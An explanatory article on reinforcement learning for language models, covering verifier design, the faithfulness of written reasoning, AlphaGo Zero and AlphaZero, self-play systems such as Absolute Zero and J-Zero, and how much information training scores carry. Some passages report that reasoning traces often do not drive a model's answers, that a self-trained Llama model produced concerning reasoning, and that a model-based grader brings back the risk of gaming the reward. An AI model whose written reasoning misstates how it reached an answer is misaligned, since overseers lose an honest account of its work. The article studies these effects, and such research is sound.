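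Xiaomi's team also changed the check by adding a grader, a model working as an agent that compares the rollouts in a group and favours accurate, efficient solutions. A plain verifier would give the same score to all rollouts that pass every test, even if they differ in quality. The grader accounted for 12.7% of the larger model's reinforcement learning cost. Because part of the score now comes from a model's judgement, the method is no longer strictly RLVR, and it brings back some of the risk that DeepSeek avoided by using rules.

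Few developers publish how they divide computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that laboratories generally used little computing power for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Eight months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) described a coding model that had twenty times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, on the same pretrained model. Its post-training used more computing power than its pretraining. However, that comparison includes all post-training, not only reinforcement learning, and a company that makes a specialised coding model may divide its computing power differently from a laboratory that makes general models.

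For the larger laboratories, the evidence is mostly indirect. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe them as "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that the data company Scale AI, whose customers include Google DeepMind and Meta, works mostly on reinforcement learning. This shows what customers order from one supplier, but not how much of their computing goes to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. The laboratories are clearly moving toward more reinforcement learning, but a general figure for its share of computing would be a guess.

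*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, most of it was best spent on pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieved little when the base model was weak. As the budget grew and the base model became strong enough, it was better to spend a larger fraction on reinforcement learning. This held for accuracy on a single attempt, but for pass@16, more pretraining could still be better.

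Pretraining remains important even where it is no longer the larger expense, and the company that does the reinforcement learning may not have done the pretraining. For Composer 2, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer, continued its pretraining on a mixture with a lot of code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, writes that better text prediction in the continued pretraining led to better results in the reinforcement learning. Cursor could list the documents it added, but it would also need the other developer's records to list every document the model was trained on.

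### Why the written reasoning is a poor record of the skill

The score depends on the model's answer, so training doesn't directly reward the reasoning for describing how the model reached it. Even if a developer saved every rollout, the millions of pages of reasoning might not be a reliable substitute for the missing source documents.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of such text. The first, causal importance, is about whether the reasoning affects the model's answer. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its original answer. They then compare p_k with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

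CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, CIR is 0 and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the end, then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

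The second property, sufficiency, is whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete every mention of the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the question and once without. If both attempts give the same answer, sufficiency is 1; otherwise it is 0. The test is lenient because a text can pass with important steps missing, so a low average is fairly strong evidence that the reasoning is inadequate.

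Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. Training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model had more or less settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. On geometry problems, by contrast, it wrote out slopes and line equations, and its answer depended on them.

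Yu and colleagues checked this by training the model again without letting it reason in writing. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that answered directly was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. Written reasoning therefore helped on some tasks and contributed little on others, and the model's accuracy alone did not show which. The main experiments used one small model, on tasks chosen to be neither trivial nor impossible for it. A larger model on harder problems may have to rely more on written reasoning.

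Two changes to the training raised both measures. For eight tasks where both were near zero, the researchers fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without them, and sufficiency reached about 0.65. Adding one of the two measures to the score also improved both, without lowering accuracy. Developers can therefore train for readable records, but ordinary RLVR does not produce them as a by-product.

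The style of the reasoning can also be a product decision. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to follow, so DeepSeek had people rewrite some of it in a conversational style for R1. A model then produced more examples by imitating theirs, and DeepSeek used the results as fine-tuning data for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the lifelike tone, with its frequent "I", mostly reflects these choices. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse at programming.

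### What people supply to a run

For R1-Zero, people's contribution was large, although it included no demonstrations of how to solve the training questions:

| What people supply | In DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| A pretrained model | DeepSeek-V3-Base, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Questions | 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic |
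| A way to check answers | Reference answers, correct options and software tests |
| A format | The template, and a reward for following it |
| Settings | 16 rollouts per question, the length limits and the number of steps |

The model received little more than a verdict of right or wrong on each of its attempts. It had no worked solutions, marks for individual steps, or advice on which method suited which problem, so it had to find working solutions, useful steps and suitable methods among those attempts.

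The quality of the check varied between subjects. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time, and GRPO would reinforce whatever reasoning preceded a correct guess. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, but someone has to write them. While building R1, DeepSeek collected several thousand competition problems whose original tests were not public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek then ran existing solutions against the new tests, discarded tests that correct solutions failed, and kept tests that exposed faulty ones. DeepSeek could therefore use existing solutions to choose the tests without training the model to imitate them.

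## Self-play, from board games to models that set their own problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without worked solutions, but people had written its questions, and its base model had trained on trillions of tokens of text. Self-play, in which a model supplies its own opponent or sets its own problems, can work without either. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It began with random parameters and the rules of Go, so nothing it learned could have come from a document or a game between people. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where "zero data" is a much weaker claim.

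### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games from training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

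AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win. The search uses these outputs to look ahead. Training repeats a loop:

1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the search tree, and the network evaluates that position.
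2. The program plays a move, favouring those that the simulations visited most often. It plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. An optimiser adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the share of visits each move received, and its value comes closer to the result of the game.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

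At each branch, a simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it, and ΣN is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is larger for moves with a high probability or few visits.

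Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. The search finds that positions after B have an average value of 0.25, compared with 0.10 after A. With c = 1, about 85% of the 1,600 simulations go through B. That share becomes the training target for B, so the update moves the network's probability for B from 10% toward 85%.

For each position, the optimiser minimises

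(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, π is a move's share of the visits, p is the network's probability for it, and the sum runs over all moves.

The loop can start without any knowledge of strategy because even a game of random moves has a winner. The network can learn from such games which positions tend to lead to wins, and slightly better evaluations lead to slightly better games.

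AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced a player that won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. Master used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games and hand-designed features. Top-level play therefore did not require human games. It is less clear whether human games held Master back, because the two programs differed in other ways too.

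Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from searching during the game. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network alone, playing its most probable move without search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

### Known patterns and new ones

Silver and colleagues searched the self-play games for joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play. They found five, including the small avalanche, and recorded when each first appeared. After three hours of training, the program concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could avoid capture. At 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals. The program later preferred a variation that professionals had not known. Silver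 and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, also report that it used unconventional strategies and new moves.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. In their first lessons, beginners learn about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves from a collection of human games. It chose the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from a separate set of professional games. The self-taught network, which had never seen a human move, chose it in 49.0% after three days of training, though it had become a stronger player than the human-trained network within the first 24 hours. By this rough measure, it had rediscovered a lot of human Go. Some of the moves on which it disagreed with professionals were presumably better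 than theirs.

### When AlphaZero acquired human chess concepts

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, applies almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes it as a generic algorithm given no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. Chess is good for studying what such a program has learned, because players have named and argued over chess concepts for centuries.

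In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for these concepts inside the network. They saved copies of it over a million training steps and ran them on positions from human games. For each copy, layer and concept, they fitted a probe, a simple linear formula for estimating the concept from the network's internal activity. One concept was whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety and piece mobility, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program.

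For concepts with a numerical value, the measure of success was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept in a position, g is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always gives the average scores 0. As controls, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

At first, Stockfish's overall evaluation could barely be read from the network. It became substantially easier to read after 16,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards r² exceeded 0.75 in layers after the tenth. Many other concepts started to become easier to read at around 32,000 steps. The network also came to represent whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so it was computing at least one move ahead without any search.

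In a second analysis, the researchers predicted the network's value output from human concepts. Material (the pieces each side has left) mattered from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility mattered from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weights of the pieces were close to those beginners learn from textbooks. Standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reached similar conclusions before seeing any of these measurements, by studying 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material and that the one at 32,000 had mostly corrected this. He attributed the improvements up to 128,000 steps mainly to better judgment of king safety and of which attacks would succeed.

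AlphaZero reached familiar chess openings by narrowing its range of first moves, whereas human players widened theirs over time. A player who chooses equally among White's 20 possible first moves has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. In three training runs, AlphaZero started at that level and fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits as it discarded bad moves. In recorded human games before 1800, almost everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, which gives an entropy of 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy of top players' first moves had risen to 1.87 bits.

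A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. The probe may also have detected something that merely tends to accompany the concept. The probes could barely detect several concepts about pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that their method put these concepts at a disadvantage by forcing each probe to use only a small part of the network. The most important limit for the question of new knowledge is that a probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined.

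### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts without names. They began with positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same point in a worse one. The researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

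v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The vector represents a feature that is consistently stronger along the better line of play, or consistently weaker if the plan works by avoiding something.

This gave many candidate concepts, some familiar and some useful in only one position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts that remained, the earlier version learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of examples as from 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play.

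The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better than patterns from human games. That removed another 27.1%. Some players may still know a concept that passes this test, since it covers only a sample of games, and only as AlphaZero's network represents them.

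Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's move and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
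| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. It gives reasonable evidence that people can learn some of these ideas, but only weak evidence of how well they learn them.

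In the clearest success, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on a concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to that same square. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because of the weakened pawn. The novelty is in how AlphaZero combined the old idea of provoking a pawn move with the long-term sacrifice.

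Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but in a later puzzle rejected the right move because it let Black try to keep an extra pawn. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. AlphaZero was never taught human principles such as bringing the king to safety early, and Schut and colleagues suggest that these principles make certain plans hard for people to trust.

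### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own exercises

Go has one fixed task and a perfect check, but language models have no equivalent game, so they need a continuing supply of new problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) have the model set its own. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one model to both propose and solve programming exercises, and a Python interpreter checks its work.

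Every exercise has a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Take a program that adds up the digits of a number and squares the result. With 123 as the input, the output is 36. The system can turn this into three kinds of exercise by hiding a different part:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input 123, and has to predict 36.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 36, and has to find an input that would produce it.
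- In induction, it has to write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

As proposer, the model receives a few of its earlier exercises and an instruction to write something different. For a deduction exercise, it writes a program and an input, which are then run in Python. If the program fails, it is discarded. Otherwise, its output becomes the correct answer. The model then attempts the exercise as solver, and training updates it in both roles.

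The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the solver's average success rate over several attempts:

proposer's reward = 1 − r̄ if 0 < r̄ < 1, and 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1

The proposer earns 0.875 for an exercise that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, 0.125 for one it gets right in seven, and nothing for one it always or never solves. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest exercises that the solver can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A well-formatted but wrong response scores −0.5, and a badly formatted one scores −1.

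The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models gained 10.9 points on mathematics tests when trained from the general Qwen model and 15.2 when trained from its coding version. Coding models trained by ordinary RLVR on problems collected by people gained 0.65 points on average. Across coding and mathematics combined, the best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, although those models had used tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

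"Zero data" here refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The system starts from a pretrained model that can already write Python, follow instructions and do mathematics. AlphaGo Zero could start from random parameters because even a random game of Go always has a winner, which gives the model something to learn from. A proposer with random parameters would almost never write a valid program, so the loop would have nothing to learn from. Even a pretrained model may be too weak, as GPT-2 was in the STaR experiments, where it failed to get started on arithmetic.

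The results also depend on the starting model. The coding version of Qwen began 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Larger coding models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The exercises were all about short programs, so much of the knowledge the models used on mathematics tests must have come from pretraining. Practice on programs may have taught them to apply it more carefully.

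A self-written curriculum can also lead to unintended reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model this way, it occasionally produced reasoning they found concerning, and they called for work on safety in this kind of training.

### Does the solver outgrow the base model?

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared Absolute Zero models at 3 and 7 billion parameters with the Qwen coding models from which they were trained. They measured pass@k on programming tests and on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The self-play models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and moved slightly ahead when given many.

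This pattern is expected if self-play mostly makes existing solutions more likely. But the base models' lead at large k was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no sign that self-play extended the range of problems the models could solve, and no firm evidence that it narrowed it. Chae and colleagues say that ordinary RLVR causes a larger drop at high k, and suggest that the changing supply of exercises helps preserve variety.

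They also see the same theoretical limit that applies to rejection sampling: training cannot reward a solution if the base model gives it zero probability. Few solutions have a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit depends on how rare a solution has to be before training never samples it.

The exercises became harder during training. Chae and colleagues collected 800 deduction exercises from different points in training and had the models answer each one eight times. Later exercises had lower success rates and longer answers. So the lack of gain at large k was not because the proposer stuck to easy exercises.

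Variety still fell during training. The researchers measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model nearly always makes the same choice. Entropy dropped for both model sizes, though it stayed higher when the model was proposing exercises than when it was solving them. The researchers also tried rewarding the proposer most for exercises with a 50% success rate, and final accuracy fell by 2%. Their results cover one system and two fairly small models, so larger models might behave differently.

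### Why self-set curricula stall

A Python interpreter can check the output of a program, but not the answer to a question in ordinary language. R-Zero, a later system, replaces the interpreter with a vote. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each question several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct.

The vote needs no outside check, but it can be wrong. Suppose the Solver gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%. The vote marks the wrong answer as correct, and training then makes the Solver give it more often. Self-play in Go cannot produce this kind of error about who won, because the rules of the game determine the winner independently of the network.

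In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero and found that it improved for two rounds and then declined. A related system, G-Zero, did the same. They did not isolate the cause in either system, but they studied a similar problem in their own.

J-Zero has a Challenger, a Solver and a third model, the Judge, which scores every answer from 0 to 1. The Challenger's reward is 1 minus the Solver's average score. With that reward alone, it might write malformed questions or repeat the same hard question, so it loses points for repetition and bad formatting. The system filters a large pool of questions, keeping those on which the Solver's scores vary most. It trains the Solver on these and then updates the Judge.

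J-Zero updates the Judge using pairs of answers in which one is probably better, made without relying on the Judge's own judgments. Some pairs contain the Solver's and the Challenger's answers to the same question. The Solver's is probably better, because training has improved only the Solver's answering. Other pairs contain an ordinary answer and one built by splitting the question into parts, solving each part and combining the results.

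Chu and colleagues checked the pairs with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, and found that the two kinds were most reliable at different times. Claude rated the Solver's answer above the Challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the questions became harder. The combined answer won 21.1% of its comparisons in the first round, so most of those training labels were wrong. It won more than half from the fourth round and eventually 70% to 80%.

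The main results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

| System | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended after ten rounds. A version with a fixed Judge matched it for three rounds and then levelled off. The researchers think the Solver had become so good that the fixed Judge could no longer tell better answers from worse ones, which left little to reward in training.

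The same table shows how much J-Zero relied on input from outside the loop. Its Judge started as a finished reward model, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained on preference data curated by people and AI. Even with this Judge fixed, J-Zero beat R-Zero by about 3.1 points on checkable tests, roughly two-thirds of its full lead of 4.7. The researchers also influenced the results for every method by using the test scores to decide when to stop training and reporting the best version before any decline.

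J-Zero's ten rounds are also a short run, since its Solver trains for only 15 steps in each, or 150 in all. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout its first run of 700,000 updates. The sizes of the updates are not comparable, but so far nobody has shown a language model improving on self-set problems for nearly as long.

Some newer systems therefore draw new problems from outside text again. Chu and colleagues mention several, including SPICE. Documents probably help because they can contain facts the model doesn't know and answers it didn't write. Chu and colleagues regard this reliance on documents as a limitation, because the chosen text limits what the model can learn and may reinforce its existing biases. But it does make a list of sources more informative, since the problems come from documents.

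### A page of rules or a web corpus

Silver and colleagues wrote a short, complete list of what they built into AlphaGo Zero. They gave the program the rules of the game, including which moves are legal, when a game ends and how to score it. They also designed the network around the board's grid and used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They took the network's general design from image recognition and used an automatic procedure to tune the search.

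Even a complete list of what a program was given can reveal almost nothing about how it plays. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess four times, changing only the random starting point. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies on the third move. Two of the trained networks gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave the alternative, an advance of the rook's pawn, 89% and 86%. All four had the same rules and training method, so nobody could have predicted from such a list which reply each network would favour.

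For the language models, the inventory has the opposite problem:

| | AlphaGo Zero | Absolute Zero Reasoner | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A pretrained Qwen model | A pretrained Qwen model and a reward model based on Llama |
| Human material behind it | The rules of Go | Qwen's pretraining text | The pretraining text of both families, and preference data |
| Source of tasks | The game | The model | The Challenger |
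| Source of the score | The rules | Python | The Judge |

The pretraining text would include many programs and mathematical arguments, so a reader could find a possible source for almost anything the trained model did. If the Absolute Zero Reasoner used an unusual programming trick, the trick might have come from a web page or from one of its own exercises. To find out which, an investigator would have to test the base model for the same trick and search the exercises for it. The search is feasible if the developer keeps the earlier exercises that the system shows to the proposer.

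## Where the information comes from when there is no text

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but the network that AlphaZero learned through self-play has tens of millions of parameters. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to ask where the information in such a network comes from. The same question applies to a language model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning without reading any new solutions. The two possible sources are the check on the model's attempts and the computation done during training.

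### Training on unchecked output

Under the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data cannot add information about whatever the data came from. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but if the camera did not capture a digit, the software can only guess it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, write the inequality for a learner as

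I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

Here M is the part of the world in question, D is what the learner has observed, B is its background knowledge, and Y is anything it produces from D and B. I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Random choices made while producing Y add no information about M, provided they are independent of M.

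If a model trains only on its own output, with no outside check, its training data contains no information about the world that wasn't already in its parameters. The retrained model therefore cannot contain more information about the world than the original did.

Zenil and colleagues add that such training has no direction. When a new model R learns from samples of an old model Q, its expected loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The first term is the old model's entropy, which R cannot change, and the second measures how far R differs from Q. The second term is zero only if the two are identical, so the best possible result is a copy. Sampling error makes the copy worse. Suppose each new model's probabilities are the frequencies in N samples from the previous one. The chance that two random answers differ then shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per round. With 100 samples a round, it falls to about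 37% of its original value after 100 rounds. Neural networks don't copy frequencies this literally, so the figure only illustrates the mechanism.

A model can get better at a task without gaining new information. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) gives a reasoning model questions without answers, and the model decides which of its own solutions to train on. This can help only if the solutions it accepts are better, on average, than all the solutions it writes. A model that is better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them meets that condition, and training then turns knowledge it already had into better answers.

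### How much a verifier adds

A verifier's verdict comes from outside the model, so the inequality no longer rules out a gain. But each verdict carries very little. If a rollout passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, where the model sees the correct answer and can gain −log₂ p bits. Some values are:

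| Pass rate | Bits from the score | Bits from seeing the answer | Scores of a million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 125 kilobytes |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 59 kilobytes |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 10 kilobytes |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 | 1.4 kilobytes |

At a pass rate of 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits of information but happens once in a hundred attempts, and a failure is so predictable that it provides only about 0.01 bits. A million such rollouts carry about as much information as a 1,700-word text file. The essay suggests that self-play works well partly because an evenly matched opponent keeps the win rate near 50%, where results provide the most information on average.

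*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, used this kind of argument to predict how small an update reinforcement learning needs. LoRA is a training method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small addition to each weight matrix. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the scores carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest version of LoRA had 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information, and the model learned as well with it as with full training. By the same count, the scores for the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training carried at most about 660 kilobytes. Thinking Machines predicted that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results too.

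Reinforcement learning provides far less information per token than pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining, but less than one ten-thousandth of a bit in reinforcement learning with rollouts of over 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth on the longest tasks. The article notes that these figures are upper limits, since a model may not learn everything available to it. Much of what it could learn from the web, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is also of little use.

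The limit of one bit per rollout also assumes that the only outside information is a pass-or-fail score. A graded score can carry more, and a rollout can also bring in more if the model runs commands or searches the web, because it then reads text it did not write. If it repeats some of that text in an attempt that scores well, training makes those words more likely. The limit therefore holds for R1-Zero's mathematics problems but not for a model that trains as an agent.

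### Why a few bits can go a long way

Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024, so selecting among things a model can already do takes little information. If a model can already work through a problem step by step but usually answers immediately, the scores only have to reinforce the better of two habits it already has.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) tested how small the change can be. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers. Random matrices, which were not trained, spread these numbers across the network. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Apart from the matrices, which have nothing to do with arithmetic, the difference between the original and trained models fits into 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run produced about 90,000 scores, so the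 model could have stored only a tiny part of the information in them.

Supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues think this is because nothing in a worked solution marks which words matter, so training pushes the model to store them all. When training uses scores instead, the features that lead to correct answers keep recurring in successful attempts, while the effects of other features cancel out over many attempts.

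The size of the gain is less certain than the size of the update. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%, a much smaller improvement. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with full training, so training 13 numbers still gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training the full model.

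Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and changed mainly in style, for example by writing longer answers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, which supports this view because Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing models token by token. It finds that reinforcement learning changes the choice of token at a few uncertain points, in favour of tokens to which the base model already gave a high probability.

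*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post replying to the bit-counting argument, accepts the counts but not the conclusion that reinforcement learning must be weak. Most of the bits in pretraining concern which word comes next, which often doesn't affect whether an attempt succeeds, while every bit of a score concerns success. The post also concedes that a few relevant bits can change a model only slightly, which is enough to improve a skill it nearly has but could never teach it English from nothing. The post describes itself as speculative, but Morris and colleagues' results fit it well.

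### Computation as a source of usable information

AlphaGo Zero is harder to explain this way, because it started from random parameters and had no existing knowledge that a few bits could select from. Strictly speaking, its wins and losses also added no information beyond the rules, which determine the result of any sequence of moves. A machine with unlimited computing power could derive perfect play from the rules without playing a game. The results are informative only to a learner that cannot do that calculation.

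Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If the list has eight entries, identifying the position of the 1 takes three bits. A learner with time to read only four entries gains two bits on average. With more time it gains the third, even though the list has not changed and the data-processing inequality still holds.

Finzi and colleagues developed a measure for learners of this kind, which they call epiplexity. Take some data X and a computing budget T. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the budget, let P* be the one that minimises

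|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. The two parts of the minimum then have separate names:

- **Epiplexity**, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the structure that the learner can extract.
- **Time-bounded entropy**, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is what still looks random to it.

A million coin flips have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has very little of either. A good pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long sequence. A learner with unlimited time would see little information in that sequence, but to one with limited time it looks like coin flips.

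The researchers tried this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained small language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. Eight bits are enough to specify any of these rules, so the length of the generating program is of almost no use in predicting how much a limited learner can learn from its output.

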